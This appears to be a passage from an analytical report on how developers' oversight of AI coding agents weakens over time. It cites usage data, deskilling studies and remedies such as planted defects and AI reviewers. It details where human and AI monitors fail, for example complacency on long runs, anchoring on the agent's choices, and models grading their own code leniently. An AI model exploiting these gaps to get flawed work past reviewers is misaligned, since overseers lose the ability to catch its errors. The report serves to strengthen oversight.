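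If the same user later turns off the prompts and interrupts 9% of turns, the interruption rate has almost doubled while the rate of stepping in has halved. With only one prompt per turn, the rate of stepping in would have started at 8%, so it would have risen slightly. Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts a typical turn contains, so we can't tell which example is closer to typical use. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same data that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

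Only some interruptions are audits, meaning checks on whether the work is right. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action was not a separate category among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done that.

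Developers in the survey gave similar answers. They most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands are presumably rarer than misunderstandings, so the ranking doesn't prove neglect, but it does suggest that people who watch an agent mainly look at whether it is doing what they wanted. The agent that writes `get_invoice` without an ownership check appears to be doing that.

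Anthropic offers other explanations for its findings. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. New users get approval prompts by default, so part of the move away from them may just be people adjusting the product to their taste. The figures also compare people at different levels of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions are unusual. Everyone in the data had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day or more. People who disliked the agent, or never came to trust it, had probably stopped using it long before then.

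Some data suggest that agents need less correction. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A sensible supervisor would intervene less as results improved. But Claude judged whether these sessions succeeded, so a session with a silent defect that both the developer and Claude missed would count as a success.

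Developers may also struggle to watch an agent through its longest turns. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy to follow, but the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. According to the studies that Bainbridge cited, people can monitor an uneventful display for only about half an hour. A developer who starts such a long run will probably do something else in the meantime, and the flight simulator experiments found complacency when people were doing other tasks while monitoring.

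During a long run, the agent has to recognise some problems itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. This helps when the agent is unsure, but not when it makes an error with confidence. For example, an agent that has copied a login check from a neighbouring function has no reason to ask whether users should see only their own invoices.

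### Whether attention goes where the risk is

If experienced users were directing their attention better, they would check dangerous work more closely than harmless work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, which allows a rough test of this, respondents gave agents a high degree of independence more often in testing (53%) and documentation (51%) than in security and compliance (39%) or planning (34%), so they made some allowance for risk. But differences between kinds of work explained only about 2% of the variation in these ratings of independence, while differences between developers explained about 28%. How closely a developer supervises an agent seems to depend much more on the developer than on the kind of work.

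Some of the remaining 70% of the variation could come from developers adjusting their supervision in ways that the averages hide. One person may review database work closely but not page layouts, while another does the reverse because their project carries different risks. But the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the others did. If risk guided developers' habits, these respondents should have been more careful.

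Anthropic's usage data show a similar mismatch between difficulty and supervision, with people less involved in complex tasks while the agent is working. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Complex work is not always dangerous, and approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds. Some customers may also review the finished result where Anthropic can't see it.

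Even a reviewer who pays close attention may not judge independently. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. For some decisions with more than one defensible answer, the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, their prior preferences cannot explain such close agreement.

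The alternatives in that experiment were all reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The result appeared within a single task, so a developer who nearly always accepts an agent's choices after six months may have been doing so from the first day. The result also affects how to interpret interruptions, because people interrupt when the agent departs from what they want, and they will do so less often if the agent has already shaped what they want.

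## Whether developers lose the skill to check the work

Using an agent for a long time could also leave developers without the knowledge they need to check its work. This could happen in several ways, which people tend to treat as a single problem called "deskilling".

Developers may lose the skill to check the agent's work. Someone who used to write access checks by hand would have thought to log in as one customer and request another's invoice, but may not after a year of leaving such code to the agent. A newer developer may never acquire the skill, because they have never had to track down a leak between two accounts. Even an expert on access control may not know their own codebase well enough to say who owns an invoice or which part of the program enforces that ownership.

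Reading code more closely does little to make up for gaps in a developer's knowledge. Suppose a developer catches an access flaw only if they read the relevant lines carefully, know that kind of flaw, and know the rule the code breaks. If each of these holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the catch rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. If the developer knows the rule only half the time, the catch rate drops to 41%, and perfectly careful reading would raise it only to 45%. A developer who doesn't know the codebase may also reject more sound changes, because they can't tell whether a check that seems to be missing is elsewhere in the code.

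### Losing a skill once held

The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from medicine, and there is little of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, looked for studies of how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it, and found only one with direct evidence of a decline.

That study concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them all.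 Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. These percentages don't measure the share of adenomas caught, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctors missed. But if adenomas were equally common in both periods, the doctors had become about a fifth less likely to find them.

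Adenomas may not have been equally common in the two groups. The later patients were slightly younger (a median of 59 years against 62), and doctors find far more adenomas in people over 60. But the later group also contained more men, who have more adenomas than women. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detection. Zhou (2025), commenting on the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argued that other differences between the patients probably remained. The study also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect how many adenomas they found.

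The clinics' workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. This was mainly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient.

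One of the study's secondary results supports these doubts. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had the software, although that difference could be due to chance. If only the software had changed, they should have found at least as many with it as they had before. Busier clinics or healthier patients would explain why detection fell both with and without the software, but so would a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

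A larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

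| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither the experienced nor the inexperienced doctors' results changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the study can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a drop of up to 24% in the odds of detection. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so gains from ordinary practice could have hidden some harm caused by the AI.

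Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of when the doctors were tested. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A decline that disappears after doctors stop using AI looks more like reduced effort than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation was that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to complacency than to forgetting. But the Norwegian doctors also did many examinations without AI, so the results could also fit a lost skill that returns quickly with practice.

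A developer who uses an agent every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors. The share of errors the developer catches could fall for as long as they keep using the agent, even if it would soon recover once they stopped.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, most of them in aircraft with computers that steer and navigate. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and recorded the pilots' errors.

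The pilots could still handle the aircraft well. Only two of them ever practised with all the steering aids off, yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they went off course on only 1 of 48 assigned courses. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, which none of them practised, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to break off a landing, and four didn't set the final course printed on their chart. Only one pilot got through the whole exercise without an error of this kind.

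The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument faults and then introduced faults. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others.

Casner and colleagues hadn't tested the same pilots earlier, so their results don't show how much anyone had declined. Navigating without a computer may just be harder than steering by hand. But they cite a 1971 study that tested pilots before and after four months without flying and found the same split. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but they got worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

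Flying is only loosely comparable to programming, but reviewing an agent's code is more like navigation and diagnosis than like steering. A developer might still write a correct loop without hesitation but lose the habit of tracing a request through the program and checking who is allowed to make it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that following along while the computer works helps preserve the skill, though people who concentrate well may just be better at both paying attention and navigating.

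Evidence from office work covers a longer period. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. There appears to be no equivalent study that tests how well the same developers review code unaided before and after months of using an agent.

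### Never acquiring the skill

Researchers can test learning more easily than forgetting, because they can give people something new to learn. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could produce the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

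Programmers who had worked with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some people spent several minutes composing a single question. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 who worked without it did not.

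The quiz covered concepts, reading code and debugging, which here meant finding and explaining errors. The gap was widest for debugging, which is worrying for anyone who will have to find an agent's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own. But the gap was narrowest for reading code, which reviewers also depend on, and the researchers had not planned this breakdown. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after more practice.

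How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the assistant's users into six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
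| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

Weighted by the number of people, the average score was about 33% for the first three patterns and about 69% for the last three, which is roughly what programmers scored without AI. The people in the last row worked almost the same way as those in the first, but then asked about the code they had received. Their result is encouraging for developers who want to keep using an agent, but the last row had only two people. People also chose their own way of working, so those who asked more questions may have been keener to learn or better at it.

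The third row resembles a common way of using an agent, in which the developer passes each error message back to it until the program runs. The participants in that row spent the longest on the tasks and learned the least. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because an agent leaves people with fewer questions to think through, but they didn't test this.

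Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with agents, but related studies were published later in 2026. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could request AI help only in the second. In the last phase, those who had requested help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. These averages show that people performed better with AI than they could without it, but not that the help caused the slower solving, because people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to want help.

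*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for signs of the same problem in the practice records of competitive programmers. Newer users practised differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with using AI. The change came from new users joining, since established users didn't seem to have changed how they practised. The study does not establish that AI caused the difference, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for evidence that AI use reduces learning.

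Some results from training are positive. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study compared only six doctors, and it used past records rather than assigning them to a type of training. The software also points out a growth and leaves the doctor to examine it, which gives a trainee more to learn from than a coding agent's finished program does.

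### Not knowing one's own codebase

A developer may keep all their general skills and still know little about a program that an agent mostly wrote. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and what code to write. In the billing service, the developer decides that customers need to see invoices, and the agent decides where the program checks who is requesting them.

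Decisions are an indirect sign of knowledge. The closest direct measurement comes from *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), a study in which first-year computer science students had up to 30 minutes for three small programs in C. Some could use ChatGPT and others Google with its AI features turned off. The researchers analysed the results of 55 students, who answered ten questions about the tasks immediately afterwards and the same ten two days later, without seeing their code.

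| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Score on the questions, same day | 41% | 53% |
| Score on the questions, two days later | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code, same day | 48% | 85% |
| Could not recall any line, two days later | 41% | 4% |

The students with ChatGPT handed in better programs but knew less about them. The gap in scores was present at the end of the session and did not grow significantly over the next two days, so these students had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. They also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24, which may account for some of the difference.

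A reviewer has little need to remember a line word for word, because they can look it up. The questions also covered general programming concepts and how the student's solution handled unusual cases, which is closer to what a reviewer needs, but the students weren't asked to find a defect. They were beginners doing three short exercises, and a professional who works in the same codebase every day has many more chances to learn it. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier study in which AI helped beginners write better Python but made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

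The students also rated how much of the submitted code was their own. Those with ChatGPT said 45% on average, and the others said 81%. An earlier section suggested that reviewers might go easy on an agent's code because it feels like their own work. The students with ChatGPT instead felt that less of the code was theirs, although they had not spent months seeing their own style in its answers.

Some practitioners fear that these losses make each other worse. Developers who write less code understand less of the project, so they review changes less well. They then learn little from a shallow review and are less prepared for the next one. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* proposes a theory of how such feedback might work, which includes reviewer skill and "comprehension debt", the code that a team owns but doesn't understand. The evidence is opinion from blog posts and Reddit threads,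 some of which language models may have written.

The same paper's GitHub records show human review of agents' work becoming more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share was approaching 14%, about the same as for human pull requests. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the one who had set the agent's task (the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%). If that person doesn't understand the change, there may be no colleague who does.

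### Developers who won't work without AI

To find out whether developers have lost skill, researchers have to get them to work without AI, which is becoming difficult. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported this problem in February after trying to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. Its 57 participants listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

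More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people, but it thinks the main cause was that developers now expect more from AI.

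Reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that anyone has lost the ability. One developer compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, and people used to Uber can generally still walk. But the reluctance would distort any study of unaided skill, because some developers would refuse to take part. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have lost half their unaided ability and the other 70 have lost none, so the average loss is 15%. If 20 of those 30 refuse, the average loss among the remaining 80 is only about 6%. The people who refuse might instead be the strongest developers, who have the most to gain from delegating, in which case the study would overstate the loss.

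In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, after an explicit warning. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules.

A test of reviewing might meet less resistance than a test of writing code, because it takes less time. Researchers could ask developers to review two sets of changes without AI at the start of a project, and two more six months later. Each time, one set would come from the developer's own project and the other from an unfamiliar program with full documentation. If developers caught a smaller share of the errors in both sets, they would have lost general skill or become less attentive. If the share fell only on their own project, they would have lost track of the codebase. A comparison group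 that wrote more of its own code would help separate the agent's effect from other changes over those months.

### Skills that agents may build

Some of the lost skills may not matter much. Few programmers today can write the machine instructions their code turns into, and most manage without that skill. Working with an agent also gives developers practice in planning, describing requirements precisely and reading a lot of code, so they may get better at these.

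Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions provides some evidence that these skills are valuable. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate expertise or above. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success in 15% of cases and novices in 4%. Expertise could come from outside programming. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which rules a script had to enforce and noticing the case it got wrong. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

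On this evidence, a billing manager who knows that customers must never see each other's invoices might be a better auditor of `get_invoice` than a fluent programmer who doesn't. But verified success meant signs such as passing tests, accepted code or a satisfied user, and `get_invoice` could produce all of these even if it let customers see each other's invoices. Claude also based its ratings partly on whether users corrected it, so the figures partly compare people who caught mistakes with people who didn't. The figures show that expertise helps people direct an agent, but not that directing an agent builds expertise. The accountant presumably learned those rules by doing accounts.

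There is better evidence that people can come to know code by reviewing it. In the study of Chromium OS, reviewers who had done more of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a security defect, but those who had written more of its lines were not significantly more likely to. A developer who reads the agent's changes carefully may therefore keep up with a codebase they no longer write. But the study's reviewers were professionals checking code that other people had written, and many had presumably learned to recognise security flaws by writing and fixing their own code. A developer who starts out with an agent may review the same files without that experience.

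## Ways to make checking independent again

A developer who has grown too used to an agent can bring in another reviewer, find ways to stay alert, add an AI reviewer, or set up the project so that less depends on close reading. Nobody appears to have tested these remedies on developers who had worked with one agent for months. The evidence comes from studies of accountants, short experiments and tests of AI code reviewers, and it is much stronger for some remedies than for others.

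### Rotation and outside review

Financial auditors often check the same company's accounts year after year. Their profession treats a long relationship as a "familiarity threat", because an auditor who knows a client well may stop questioning what its managers say. US regulators therefore require a new partner to take charge of the audit periodically, though the audit firm can keep the client indefinitely, as CFO Dive explains.

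The best evidence for rotation comes from China. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014) counted audit adjustments, which are corrections the auditor requires before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in a new partner's first year, which suggests that a fresh reviewer notices more, but also in the departing partner's last year. In its summary of the study, which covered 6,341 company-years, Singapore Management University suggests that departing partners corrected the accounts before a successor saw them. New partners did not later reverse those adjustments, according to ACCA (2018), an accountants' professional body, so the extra corrections were not just differences of opinion.

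Studies in the United States are less encouraging. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little benefit from bringing in a new one. Their data covered 3,300 companies and 2,385 rotations, according to CPA Practice Advisor. Kuang and Li, in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, found no material improvement either, and limited evidence that accounts were more likely to contain a serious error after a rotation, particularly when the audit firm was fairly new to the client. A new partner knows less about the company and may not recognise what is unusual.

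The two countries' results may differ partly because of what the researchers counted. Like rejected pull requests, audit adjustments increase when a reviewer catches more errors, but also when the reviewer becomes stricter or there are more errors to catch. The Chinese study therefore can't measure the share of errors caught. The American results also come from firms that prepared for the change of partner, for example by having the next partner shadow the current one. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), an earlier version of the American paper, found that changing the whole audit firm was more disruptive than rotating the partner.

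Rotation has a similar drawback in software, where reviewers of Chromium OS caught more security defects in files they had often reviewed before. A team can avoid this by keeping the developer who knows the code and adding an outsider for the most dangerous changes. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, recommends sending changes to payment logic, authorization rules and database structure to an engineer who owns that area, as Kerner reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (2026). If 5% of 1,000 changes are of this kind and each takes half an hour to review, the second reviews take 25 hours. The Chinese results suggest that a second review might also make the first reviewer more careful.

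An outside reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first reviewer misses. Outsiders have not spent months absorbing the agent's habits, but Knight and Leveson's students showed that people who have never met can still make the same mistakes.

### Planted defects with feedback

Airport security screeners rarely see a real weapon, so their scanners insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and then show whether the screener caught each one. A software team could do the same with a tool that inserts a defect into some of an agent's changes, reveals it as soon as the reviewer decides, and removes it before the change goes any further. This would address reviewers' tendency to lose attention when defects are rare.

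The earlier formula for the best threshold, c, gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. With a d′ of 1.68 and 2% of changes defective, the best threshold for a reviewer who considers missed defects and false alarms equally bad catches only 7% of defects. Suppose the team adds 89 planted defects to every 1,000 real changes, so that 10% of what the reviewer sees is defective. The best c falls from 2.32 to 1.31, and the catch rate rises to 32%. The reviewer then stops about six of the 20 real defects instead of one, but also stops about 15 more sound changes and has 89 extra changes to review.

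The calculation assumes that d′ stays the same, so it applies to a reviewer who has become too ready to approve. Feedback might also teach people what to look for. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught more defects after learning their first-round results, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

Planted defects would also let a team estimate its catch rate, which it can't do from project records. The estimate would be rough. A developer who catches 20 of 40 planted defects probably has a true rate between 35% and 65%, so the test could reveal a large drop but not a slight decline.

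*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) used this method to test the checks on AI-written scientific code. The checks stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. The researchers also included 69 changes without a planted defect, and the AI reviewers that detected the most defects also rejected the most of these changes. When the researchers checked the reasons for rejections, they found that one AI reviewer had rejected 46 defective changes, 44 of them because of the planted defect. A team testing its developers would need the same precautions, because a developer can reject a change over its variable names without noticing that a permission check is missing.

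For permission prompts, Anthropic's study with paid testers offers a safe method, because it changed only the text on the screen. For code, someone must ensure that no planted defect reaches customers, and the defects must resemble the agent's own mistakes. A developer who gets good at finding planted typing errors is no better protected against an agent that omits permission checks, because the agent's errors and the developer's misses still overlap as much as before.

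### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are obstacles that make people think before they accept an answer. A common kind, meant to prevent automation bias, requires people to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several forcing functions on 199 people in 2021. According to Jarmak, the forcing functions reduced overreliance on the AI but did not eliminate it, while explanations did not reduce it.

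*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies from other settings, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. This is a reason to doubt that longer pull request descriptions will make developers more careful.

Forcing functions don't always work either. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research also found that the most effective forcing functions were often those that users considered frustrating or cumbersome.

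In code review, a developer could write down what a change must guarantee, and one way it might fail, before opening the diff or reading the agent's description. This should help, because Kaufman and colleagues observed that people who suspected nothing seldom looked for a counterexample. An older study of formal code inspections, described in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, gives some support for reading alone first. The reviewers found most of the defects while preparing separately, before they met to discuss the code.

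Writing for two minutes about each of 30 changes a day would take an hour. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text, and that an extra step under an impossible deadline may leave less time for the changes that matter most. A form required for every change would probably soon get as little attention as a permission prompt, so it makes more sense to require one only where a defect would do serious harm.

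### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, and it can read every line of every change. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an influential early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to point out errors in code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and asked other contractors to review the results. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, yet both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did.

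CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports, so they helped mainly by removing bad comments. Contractors did poorly without CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues attribute mostly to shorter reviews and gaps in the contractors' knowledge. The paper also notes that better reviewers surely exist.

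Experienced developers gained less in a controlled experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). This appears to be the experiment mentioned earlier, in which AI-written reviews led developers to more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. The 29 developers reviewed small programs containing 48 planted problems. They worked alone, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review listing every planted problem, which the researchers presented as AI-written.

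In one experiment, developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT raised and looked mainly at the places its review mentioned. An AI review can therefore draw attention away from problems it missed. Developers could avoid some of this by reading the code before the AI's review, but the experiment didn't test that order. Even the complete review saved them no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

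Today's AI reviewers are much stronger. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues found in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that GPT-5 caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could search the whole codebase and run programs. The reviewer that OpenAI built as a result commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote entirely by itself. The person responsible changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on people's pull requests.

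OpenAI deliberately made this reviewer less sensitive than it could have been, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a comment is worth making only if the expected benefit of catching a real bug exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm. Some defects therefore pass without comment, and OpenAI warns teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

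In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI reviewers made and 56.5% of those that people made. Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, since developers may reject good suggestions or accept bad ones. But even rejected suggestions take time to consider.

AI review does not necessarily reduce a team's workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, and those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. In a randomized trial at Meta, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written fixes because they felt responsible for checking those too. Meta solved this by showing the fixes to the code's author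 and collapsing them for the reviewer.

Some tools try to direct human attention instead of adding comments. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Rigby, 2026) describes one that ranks the parts of a change that most need human scrutiny and measures how far the agent's code departs from what the developer wanted. In a trial rollout, the second feature lowered the tool's measure of misaligned code by 5.76 points more. But if reviewers treat a ranking as Tufano's participants treated ChatGPT's comments, they will skim the parts ranked last.

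### What a model misses in its own work

Kerner reports that 47% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in LeadDev's 2026 survey said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and benefits if companies decide they need a separate reviewer. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. One OpenAI team has gone further and made human review optional. Its agents review their own and each other's changes until all the agent reviewers approve, according to OpenAI's *Harness engineering*.

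A model that checks its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found that judge models were especially generous to models from the same company. Asking for the check in the same conversation can also make it less reliable. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of their own code. The models rated a working solution above a broken one in about 99% of pairs when the code appeared in a new conversation, but in 89% when they wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

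This bias appeared when the code was among the model's own earlier replies, but not when the model was only told that it had written the code. Starting a new conversation therefore removes much of the problem with almost no effort, though it doesn't give the model any knowledge it lacked before.

Using a different model may add more, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text written by a Claude model. Two reviews by Claude in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. On code alone, Claude's single reviews scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's on a measure that combines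 errors found with false reports. Song is the study's only author and used a program to match review comments to errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested two reviewers on programs that were written by a small Claude model and had passed their visible tests. Programs that failed a further set of hidden tests counted as defective. One reviewer was an OpenAI model and the other a stronger Claude model. Each read every program eight times, and the table counts a program as stopped if any reading raised an objection of the stated kind.

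| Reviewer | Objection counted | Defective code stopped | Correct code stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | Serious only | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.5 |
| Claude model | Serious only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.0 |
| OpenAI model | Any | 34.5% | 19.3% | 0.5 |
| Claude model | Any | 59.1% | 34.0% | 0.6 |

The reviewer from the same company looks useless if only serious objections count, but with minor ones included, it was at least as good as the other reviewer at telling defective code from correct code. It flagged many of the problems but seldom rated them serious enough to stop the change. The two models also ran with different settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coming from the same company.

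A model's preference for its own code may partly be a preference for its own style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while other models judging the same pairs chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the gap came from Claude favouring documented code. After the researchers standardised the code's appearance, no significant preference remained. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no such bias when models considered machine-verifiable corrections to their own drafts.

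Missing information may be a bigger obstacle than bias. In Dong's study, 57 of the 110 defective programs were not flagged by any reviewer model from the three families tested. Two AI raters judged that the written descriptions of 44 of those 57 did not settle what the program should do. Switching to a reviewer from another company would not supply the missing requirements.

### Tests, types and proofs

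Developers can write such rules as tests before the agent writes any code. The tests then run the same way however tired or trusting the reviewer is. This protects against every cause of decline except not knowing the rule.

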